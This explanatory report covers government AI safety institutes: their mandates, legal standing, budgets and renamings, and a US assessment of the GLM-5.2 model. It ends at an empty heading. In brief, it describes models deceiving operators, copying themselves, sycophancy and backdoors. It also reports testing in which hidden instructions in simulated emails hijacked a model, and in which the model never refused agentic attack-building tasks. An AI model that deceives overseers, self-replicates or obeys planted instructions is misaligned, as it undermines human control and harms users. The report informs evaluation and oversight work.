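# Government technical AI safety bodies: mandates, research and role in regulation

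## What a technical AI safety body is

A technical AI safety body is a government organisation whose main work is to test and study the most advanced AI models for serious risks. These risks include models helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. Britain opened the first such body, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in November 2023. The United States announced its own in the same week, and about ten other governments have followed in some form. Most of these bodies cannot give companies orders. They report what a model can do to ministers, other agencies and the developer, and the developer normally decides whether to release it.

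### Frontier models and evaluations

An AI model is the trained program behind a chatbot or a software agent. Developers produce it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the program does well at predicting text and solving tasks, rather than by coding each ability by hand. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. In the AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability, two recent Chinese models with freely downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A dangerous ability that testers find in a closed model in spring may therefore be available in a downloadable model by autumn, and developers cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

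An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A tester might give a model a practice network to break into and record how far it gets, or try to talk it past its refusals and then ask for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. The British body's founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), came from the science ministry that first housed it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It set out four areas for early tests:

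- abilities that would help someone do harm, for instance in cybercrime or weapons acquisition
- effects on society, such as manipulation and biased outputs
- the strength of the safeguards around a model
- abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or copying itself without help

The ministry acknowledged that evaluators can underestimate a system, and said the institute would not use its tests to declare any system "safe". This is because a model that completes a dangerous task is known to be capable of it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been given poor prompts or tools by the tester.

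### What governments did not know in 2023

A model's abilities come out of training, so even its developer has to test it to learn what it can do. In 2023 most of that testing took place inside a few companies. DSIT wrote that governments could not verify the results and that the companies' safety work followed no common standard of quality. Developers also had no clear channel for telling a government what they had found, and competition law and worries about trade secrets limited what they told each other. Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" and admitted being surprised by the pace of progress. The institute's stated mission was accordingly to "minimise surprise".

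The ministry was making the case for its own new organisation, so it had reason to stress the gap. The companies did not dispute the gap, although they stood to lose some privacy. In a statement that accompanied the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, described government capacity to measure models as critical to managing their risks. Such support was easy to give at a launch, and it did not commit anyone to handing over a model.

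Companies also lacked knowledge that governments had. A company may know its model thoroughly but not know which details of a weapons programme are hard, because that knowledge is secret. DSIT therefore argued that only governments can run evaluations that touch national security. This is probably the best reason for a public body to do the testing itself, because a government that only lacked information could have required companies to publish their results or paid an outside firm to check them.

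### Regulators, standards organisations and other neighbours

A regulator has legal power to make or enforce binding rules. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, for example, enforces data protection law and can fine companies that break it. It is one of four regulators that coordinate their work on digital services, including AI, according to the Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence*. UK AISI has no comparable legal power. Its founding paper stated that it "is not a regulator" and gave it no responsibility for release decisions. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, described the American centre similarly in May 2025. He said a government office could tell people whether someone had checked a model, but "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

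Standards organisations write agreed specifications, which are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. In the United States, the safety body is part of a standards organisation: it is a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Department of Commerce. The centre tests models and drafts voluntary guidance on how others should test them. One draft, open for public comment until 22 February 2027, covers how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

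Research funders pay other people to do research. Britain's ARIA, for example, funds ambitious and risky research projects. UK AISI also gives grants, but grants are not its main business. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want the institute to work with ARIA on new research programmes but warn it against becoming a funder itself, because its technical staff, who number more than a hundred, are its most valuable asset.

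An intelligence agency, such as Britain's GCHQ, may understand hackers better than any safety body does, but it collects secrets for its own government and publishes little. A private evaluator's daily work is the closest to a safety body's. Apollo Research, a British company, tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour, and its experiments can look much like the government's. However, it has no right to see state secrets, and it needs clients, which is why DSIT wanted public evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". A publicly funded body doesn't need clients, but it still needs companies to cooperate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model.

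### How the bodies came about

The British government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a permanent successor on 26 October, as Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. A week later Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and on its second day, 2 November, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The government presented the team, which had existed for four months by then, as the first inside any G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

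Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took over only the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the ministry kept the work of finding new uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capability. This separated the body that looked for dangers from the officials who promoted the technology. The two moved closer together in July 2026, when a new prime minister broke up the science ministry. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, took over AI strategy, AI adoption across the public sector and the institute, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

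Days later, on 1 November 2023, the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute, and the next day Britain listed it as a partner. Britain also agreed to develop tests with Singapore, where the Infocomm Media Development Authority would do the work. The American institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST (NIST, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its vocabulary (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

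Other governments followed through 2024 and 2025, and many of their bodies joined an international network. Germany's government formally decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI Safety and Security Institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's scope as unsettled. Names and hosts below are as of late 2026 for the UK and the US, and as of each body's founding or announcement elsewhere.

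| Country | Name | Host | Year founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AI Safety Institute until February 2025) | Cabinet Office | 2023 |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | NIST, Department of Commerce | 2023 |
| European Union | AI safety unit of the EU AI Office | European Commission | 2024 |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | 2024 |
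| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | 2024 |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 2024 |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | 2024 |
| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the Directorate General for Enterprise | 2025 |
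| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | 2025 |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced 2025 |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of universities, laboratories and state research institutes | 2025 |
| Germany | AI Safety and Security Institute | In preparation | Decided 2026 |

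Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain with organisations like the British one, but any such count depends on how strictly one defines "government organisation". Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. France's institute links several state bodies and has no legal personality of its own. The Chinese association fits this description least well. It is mainly a diplomatic counterpart to UK AISI, representing China's AI safety researchers abroad, and its members are existing institutions that continue their own work.

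Even the American entry is not fully settled. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to the news site The Information, which cited a White House official. According to the same account, those two advisers had already been helping to manage the centre for six months.

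### Two borderline cases

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Its safety unit employs technical specialists who study the same dangers as their British counterparts. But the Commission can also demand documents from developers, and Article 92 of the Act allows the Office to evaluate a model to check that its developer is complying with the law. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office as a whole is therefore a regulator, and it has other jobs, such as promoting AI in European industry. The safety unit fits the definition if a technical safety body can be part of a regulator. Unlike in Britain, a bad test result can become evidence in a case against the company.

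The US National Security Agency (NSA) has a role in assessing frontier AI models, although it was intercepting foreign communications and protecting the government's most sensitive networks for decades before such models existed. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a classified process to measure how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models meet the threshold to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out reading this as a licensing requirement.

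Although access is voluntary, Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that a developer cannot opt out of the NSA's judgement and may never learn of it, since the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate". Once a model is on the market, the NSA can test it without asking, as anyone can, but the agency would like to see models sooner. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, telling an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models."

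The NSA performs a safety body's central task, testing models, but it does not meet the definition of a technical safety body because testing is a small part of its work and the order gives it only one risk to measure. In the United States, the NSA and NIST's centre now share this task. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the lead on unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, including cyber abilities. The NSA makes the classified judgement on those same cyber abilities, and the order requires only that the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, be consulted on the design of the process.

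## How mandates are written, and what they rest on

A body's mandate is the set of tasks and limits in the document that founds or directs it. In Britain and the United States, ministers and officials wrote these documents without a vote in the legislature. The main British text is a policy paper from November 2023. The American one is a list of six tasks that the commerce secretary announced in June 2025 and NIST still uses with small changes of wording. Both governments can rewrite these mandates quickly, and both have done so. The European Union wrote the equivalent tasks into legislation, which is much harder to change.

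### The British founding paper

DSIT presented *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* as a command paper, a type of document that ministers lay before Parliament for information. In it, DSIT gave the institute three core functions:

- to develop and run evaluations of advanced AI systems, covering their abilities, their security and their effects on society
- to do basic research on AI safety, partly through exploratory projects with outside researchers
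- to pass information between governments, companies, universities, civil society and the public

DSIT gave the institute a research function because it thought that tests might have built-in limits as a way of judging risk, and that a government that finds a danger also needs some means of reducing it. It confined this research to questions that universities and companies could not or did not take up. Under the heading of information exchange, it suggested that the institute might act as a "trusted intermediary" among developers and help set up a way for academics and the public to report harms from AI systems already in use. The paper set no deadline for either suggestion.

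DSIT explicitly ruled out the institute acting as a regulator or certifying systems as safe, and wrote that the institute "will not determine government regulation". In the definitions at the end of the paper, DSIT added that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test and sets no conditions for releasing a model, so neither developers nor ministers can cite a result as a government pass or fail. DSIT also named nobody in the paper who must act on an alarming result, and wrote only that it was developing processes for companies to respond to the institute's findings.

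Much of the remaining wording leaves room for discretion. Companies exchange information with the institute "on a voluntary basis", and the institute shares its findings "appropriately". The leading developers had promised the earlier taskforce priority access to their systems, and ministers "will seek" the same for the institute. The institute will "initially perform" the three functions, and it may adjust its activities as long as they serve its mission. Its scope is also wide, covering both open-source and closed systems, as well as narrow systems built for a single task if they could do great harm, which would include some specialised biology models.

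This looseness made sense in 2023, when nobody knew which risks would grow fastest, but it makes the institute hard for outsiders to hold to account. A member of Parliament who thinks the institute tests too few models or publishes too little cannot name a duty it has failed to carry out.

### What it means to be a directorate

UK AISI began as a directorate, or division, of DSIT. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, it is now part of the Cabinet Office. A directorate has no legal identity apart from its ministry, so it cannot own property, sign contracts or go to court in its own name. Any contract it negotiates is legally the ministry's. Its staff are civil servants, and a minister answers to Parliament for their work.

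The institute's legal position also explains why it depends on goodwill. British ministers can hire researchers, buy computing time and ask companies for help without special authority, but they generally need an Act of Parliament to compel a company to cooperate, and no Act gives the institute that power. By contrast, Parliament gave the Information Commissioner's Office its powers, and ministers could not remove them by announcement alone.

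Ministers have changed UK AISI twice without legislation. On 14 February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's list of its own organisations closed the old institute's entry that day with the reason "changed name", which suggests that the same unit carried on. A written ministerial statement, which goes on the parliamentary record without a debate, described the new focus as serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute was to set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and to work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's founding paper, which DSIT last updated in January 2024, still lists biased outputs among the subjects for early tests.

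The other change came in July 2026, in Andy Burnham's first week as prime minister. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described responsibility for technology policy as scattered across government and reported that experts were divided over the result. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet of 22 July gave the institute's move one sentence. At the same time, Burnham created an AI Taskforce, with a prime ministerial adviser, to direct the government's overall strategy and pursue growth from AI.

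This moved the institute closer to the prime minister, which may well give its warnings more weight. But Burnham could have closed the institute the same way, and in the same week he scrapped the previous government's digital identity scheme.

### The American task list

The American mandate has changed more than the British one. At its founding, the US AI Safety Institute was to help the Commerce Department carry out its duties under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed a few days before. According to the department's announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers to study emerging risks. It would also coordinate with similar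 institutes in allied countries. In a strategic vision of May 2024, NIST based the institute's work on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived because the Commerce Department could keep a centre inside NIST without the order, but its purpose soon changed. When Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out a new mandate of six tasks. That mandate barely changed when the centre was renamed again. In the current list, published by NIST, "AI" has become "SI", and references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory have become references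 to NIST organisations or staff in general.

The first of the centre's six tasks is to work with the rest of NIST on guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. This task is the closest to the 2023 mandate, but it is narrower and no longer includes work on authenticating AI-generated content. The word "safety" does not appear in any of the six tasks.

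The centre must also make voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security. These evaluations must focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but "demonstrable" favours those that a tester can already show in an experiment. A team that wanted to study how people might lose control of a future model would have to argue that this risk counted as demonstrable.

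Two tasks concern foreign systems, and neither has a counterpart in the 2023 announcement. The centre must compare the abilities of American and "adversary" systems, track how widely people adopt foreign ones, and assess the state of international competition. It must also look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to bypass a system's normal controls. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, the centre can do this work without an agreement with the developer. NIST's page features its assessment of GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Some of the work is about safety, since a backdoor can harm a model's users, but measuring who is ahead is closer to economic intelligence.

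The centre must coordinate with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies, which are supposed to develop test methods and run evaluations with it. This gives a small civilian office a way to get knowledge it lacks, for instance about weapons. But this task gives the centre no authority to call on other agencies' staff or laboratories, so their help depends largely on how useful they find the centre.

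The centre's last task is to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and to work for "U.S. dominance" of international standards. In 2023 the equivalent task was to align its work with that of allied institutes. Governments commonly defend their industries in standards negotiations, and a technical office can advise them well, but there is some tension between this task and testing. If the centre found that an American model gave real help to someone building a weapon, that finding would be evidence for the kind of foreign rule the centre might have to oppose. The mandate does not separate the two tasks or give either priority.

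In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* reported that the AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme, had given CAISI seventeen assignments beyond the six tasks. They ranged from security research to analysis of global competition. Recruits were offered projects such as testing whether hidden backdoors can be detected, checking the statistical validity of benchmarks, measuring political bias in foreign models, and studying how much AI raises people's productivity.

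None of the six tasks requires the centre to publish its results. This mattered in August 2026, when members of Congress began asking why it had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Legislators can ask such questions and withhold money, but they had no publication duty in the task list to cite. DSIT's promise to share UK AISI's findings "appropriately" is only slightly firmer than having no duty to publish.

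### Who could change the mandate, and how fast

The table compares these arrangements by who could rewrite or abolish the mandate and how long that would take. It adds two contrasting cases: the EU AI Office, whose tasks rest on legislation, and Singapore's institute, which the government placed in an existing university centre. The times are rough estimates based on the kind of decision required.

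| Body | What the mandate rests on | Who could change or end it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Policy paper and later ministerial statements | Prime minister or responsible minister | Days |
| CAISSI | Commerce secretary's task list and presidential policy | President or commerce secretary | Days |
| EU AI Office | EU AI Act, with a Commission decision that set up the Office | Parliament and Council for the legal tasks; Commission for the internal organisation | Months or years for the tasks; weeks for the organisation |
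| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Government designation of a university centre | Government for the role; university for the centre | Weeks or months |

In the United States, control of the centre may change without even a published decision. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that two White House advisers, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, help manage CAISSI at Lutnick's invitation. That invitation apparently changed who ran the centre without changing its tasks. If Congress set the centre's duties in statute, a president would need new legislation to remove them.

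The EU's AI Office rests on a Commission decision and on the EU AI Act. The Commission created the Office in January 2024, before the Act was in force. The Act then gave the Commission responsibility for supervising general-purpose models, and Article 64 requires the Commission to develop expertise in AI through the Office. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, would have to amend the Act to end those tasks. The Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. An amendment could move faster, but it would still go through both institutions in public.

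The Act does not, however, mention the Office's safety unit, so the Commission can merge it with another unit, rename it or move its specialists without outside approval. The Act's requirement to supervise models protects those specialists only indirectly, because the Commission would find supervision hard without people who know how to test models.

Singapore's approach spreads the risk differently, because a university employs the researchers. If the government withdrew the Digital Trust Centre's role as safety institute, the country would lose its official representative in talks with other institutes, but the centre could continue as a research group for as long as it found funding. Using an existing institution also means the government does not have to recruit a new team. But the centre has other work, and its university has its own priorities.

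The EU's statutory approach may not suit every government. A statute would protect a body from a hostile minister and could give it the power to demand information, but it would take time to write, whereas the British institute opened a week after its announcement. Legislators drafting an Act in late 2023 would also have had to commit to a list of risks when, as DSIT admitted, the field was highly uncertain.

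The record since then gives some support to both sides. UK AISI has continued under three prime ministers and outlasted the ministry that housed it. The American centre survived a change of party in the White House and the revocation of the executive order it was set up to support. Informal foundations have not so far caused either body to close, but they have let each government change what its body looks for with little notice and no vote. A statute listing the risks to study would probably have made the changes of 2025 slower and more public, though a legislature with a friendly majority might have approved them anyway.

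### Budgets and staff

A body's task list is a poor guide to how much work it can do. In Britain, the taskforce that became UK AISI began with £100 million. DSIT promised in 2023 to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. In later spending plans, DSIT set aside £66 million for 2025–26 and then £60 million, about 9% less before inflation, for each of the four years to 2029–30.

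The government has since reversed direction, announcing an additional £120 million (about $161 million) for the institute on 23 October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This would raise the institute's annual budget from £60 million to £90 million if spread evenly over four years, or triple it for one year if spent all at once. The same package included £100 million for a separate national AI Biosecurity Lab.

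The staff has also grown. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that it had hired 23 technical researchers and wanted a team of 50 to 60 by the end of that year. The AI Security Institute later reported more than 100 technical staff, plus people working on policy, operations and strategy. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing, which DSIT promised in 2023 through the AI Research Resource, a national pool of computers that was to include the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Running the same test hundreds of times on a large model can take a lot of computing, so this access may be worth much more than the budget figure suggests.

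CAISSI receives $10 million a year. A November 2026 Associated Press report, carried by ABC News, put this at about one-eighth of the British figure. That ratio matches the planned £60 million (about $80 million at that autumn's exchange rate), so it appears to leave out the extra £120 million. Including even a quarter of the extra money would lower the ratio to about one-twelfth.

If one specialist costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing, outside experts or laboratory work. That is fewer than two people for each of its six standing tasks and the seventeen from the Action Plan. On the same assumption, 100 technical staff would cost UK AISI about $25 million a year, leaving some $55 million for its other employees, grants, contractors and experiments that take months.

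With that money the American centre can keep a competent testing team, write guidance and examine a handful of important models in depth, especially if it focuses on one kind of risk. It would struggle to run large studies with human volunteers, fund much outside research, or test every major release for cyber, biological and chemical risks at once. Britain's budget allows a broader programme, but it is also small compared with what developers spend on the models.

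CAISI can supplement its budget with outside help. When recruiting, NIST offered guest researcher positions and collaborations with non-profit organisations as well as federal jobs, and it sought biologists and cybersecurity experts as well as software engineers. Other agencies can share expertise, and developers can provide technical help with tests of their own models. Each of these arrangements makes the centre rely on people whose priorities it does not set. The centre has also lost staff, and the head of NIST has had to double as its acting director since the last director resigned. Those asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support include OpenAI, one of the companies whose models it exists to test.

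## Which risks count: safety, security and national interest

AI safety, in the broad sense that gave the first institutes their name, covers serious harm from an AI system whether or not anyone intends it. In this sense, a model is unsafe if it recommends a fatal drug dose, marks down job applicants because of their race or ignores its operators' instructions. Security is protection against people who intend harm, and officials use the word in two senses. The security of an AI system is its resistance to attack, for instance by someone who hides instructions in an email that a software agent will read. National security means protecting the country, which an AI system can endanger by helping someone make a weapon or break into a power station's network.

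Safety and security overlap where harm requires both a capable model and a hostile person. A model that doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests, for example, is a concern under both. Safety also covers harms that involve no attacker, such as biased decisions or unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. Loss of human control is harder to classify because it needs no outside attacker, but testers can treat a model that deceives its operators as the attacker. A government that replaces "safety" with "security" may therefore drop a large part of a body's work or hardly any of it.

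### What Britain dropped

Britain renamed its institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These statements are compatible only if the institute had been doing little about bias. The exclusion at least narrowed the institute's stated remit, because its founding paper had listed biased outputs among the subjects for early tests.

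Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, saying that his department would now deal with bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme to support remedies for discrimination. Kyle also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from", open or closed. He kept one risk that involves no human attacker, writing that danger might come from the models themselves. For this he cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

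The AI Security Institute's work after its renaming covered much more than security. Its research agenda of May 2025 included cyber and criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence, the trade site UKAuthority reported. The institute included the use of AI to "manipulate, persuade, deceive, or imperceptibly influence humans" under human influence. In April 2026 it published work on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, which few people would call a security threat. A week later it announced a collaboration with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience. Bias is the only subject the institute clearly dropped with the renaming, and its clearest addition was the criminal misuse team.

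### Two American renamings

Howard Lutnick gave a more combative reason for the American change of June 2025. He complained of censorship in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. But the old institute worked through voluntary guidance and could not limit anyone, so his remark is better read as a signal that the centre would side with AI developers.

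Some outsiders saw little change. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI policy in the public interest, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The centre did continue to test models for dangerous abilities, but it also gained the job of assessing foreign models and the race between countries, and this has shaped what it publishes.

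The second renaming has so far changed only the vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in new documents other than laws. The law firm Wiley Rein points out in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. That definition covers software as simple as a spam filter. The only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's social media followers, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

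A substantive change could still follow, because the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, until late November to propose a new definition to Congress. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, already uses the term more strictly. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, he reserves it for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects, while "artificial intelligence" also covers chess engines. If Congress adopted a similar definition, the tasks assigned to CAISSI would cover far fewer systems, though probably still the ones CAISSI spends most of its time on.

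### Demonstrable risks and a Chinese model

Under its task list, the American centre, CAISI, is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" to national security and study adversaries' models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed on 8 July, did both. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning its weights are free to download, and CAISI ran it on servers it rented. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its copy worked properly.

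The centre measured general ability, hacking ability, resistance to hijacking and the strength of the model's refusals. The table gives the ability scores as percentages, with margins of error up to about five points. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are Anthropic's models, GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is another Chinese open-weight model.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
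|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Attacks on known browser flaws | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | not available |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 32 (estimate) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 43.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 73.6 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 73.5 |
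| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 95.5 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.7 |

These models now score about the same on the mathematics tests, and most of the difference between them is in hacking and software. PortBench deserves more weight than the other tests because the centre wrote it and keeps it private, so developers cannot have trained their models on its questions. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 36 points on PortBench but by only 6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified. The gap may be wider on PortBench partly because that test is harder. Still, Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, while the centre found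 that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

To combine the scores, the centre borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The overall ranking used results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. On the centre's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about 91% of the time.

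By this measure, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months before it, and its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, released about four months before it. Separate tests by the British institute gave a similar result, putting the hacking gap at four to seven months.

The results on security were mixed. The centre hid malicious instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office. None of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried hijacked GLM-5.2, but attacks tailored to the model by an automated system eventually did. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed models.

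The model also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused when the centre ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved building real attacks. It answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

The assessment has several limits, most of which the centre acknowledged:

- Anyone who runs an open-weight model can strip out its refusals, so the safeguard results show only how easily a person could misuse it by typing requests.
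- The American models had their developers' extra filters switched on for the safeguard tests, and the Chinese models had none. This matches what a user who downloads the weights would face, but Z.ai's own online service might behave differently.
- The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail. It did not measure whether the answers were right.

In the published assessment, the "demonstrable" risk was mostly the cyber risk. A tester can demonstrate hacking ability by having a model break into a test system. Nobody can safely demonstrate a biological attack, so for that risk the centre instead measured whether a model would answer questions. The assessment has no tests for chemical weapons, backdoors or foreign influence, although the task list names all three.

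### Can one body test and promote?

The centre also included business news in the assessment, reporting that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and that its market value rose from $7 billion at its stock market listing in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. This may interest investors and trade officials, but it has no bearing on whether the model is dangerous.

The figures in the assessment do not look like propaganda, because a body that wanted only to flatter American industry would probably have published less. The centre credited a Chinese company with the best open-weight model in the world and with better resistance to hijacking than its open-weight rivals. It also explained its methods in detail, and most of the benchmarks are public and the weights are free to download, so others can repeat much of the work.

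Promotion is more likely to affect how the centre presents a result and which results it releases. Mythos Preview, an American model, has the highest ExploitBench score in the table, at 57.2%. That is good news for the United States in a report about national competition, but a reader worried about cyberattacks would notice that the model best at building them is American. The centre's summary compares countries, and it highlights GLM-5.2's weak safeguards but includes little about the more powerful models above it.

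Selective publication is a bigger problem, because accurate tests can still leave a false impression if the public mainly sees the ones on foreign models. The month after NIST published the GLM-5.2 assessment, members of Congress were asking about safety reports that the centre no longer released.

The people in charge of CAISSI also have other aims. Kratsios, who helps manage it from the White House, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should avoid new international structures that might hold back innovation. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* reads: "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." A tester inside such a government can be honest, but outsiders will reasonably want evidence that it publishes unfavourable results about American models. CAISSI could provide some of that evidence by committing in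 advance to release the same set of results for every important model, American or foreign.

Britain has partly avoided this conflict by making other officials responsible for promoting the industry. But the press release announcing its institute's new name also announced a partnership with Anthropic to help the economy grow. A separate unit of the science ministry had negotiated the partnership, but one minister was then responsible both for testing Anthropic's models and for winning the company's business.

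### Political persuasion

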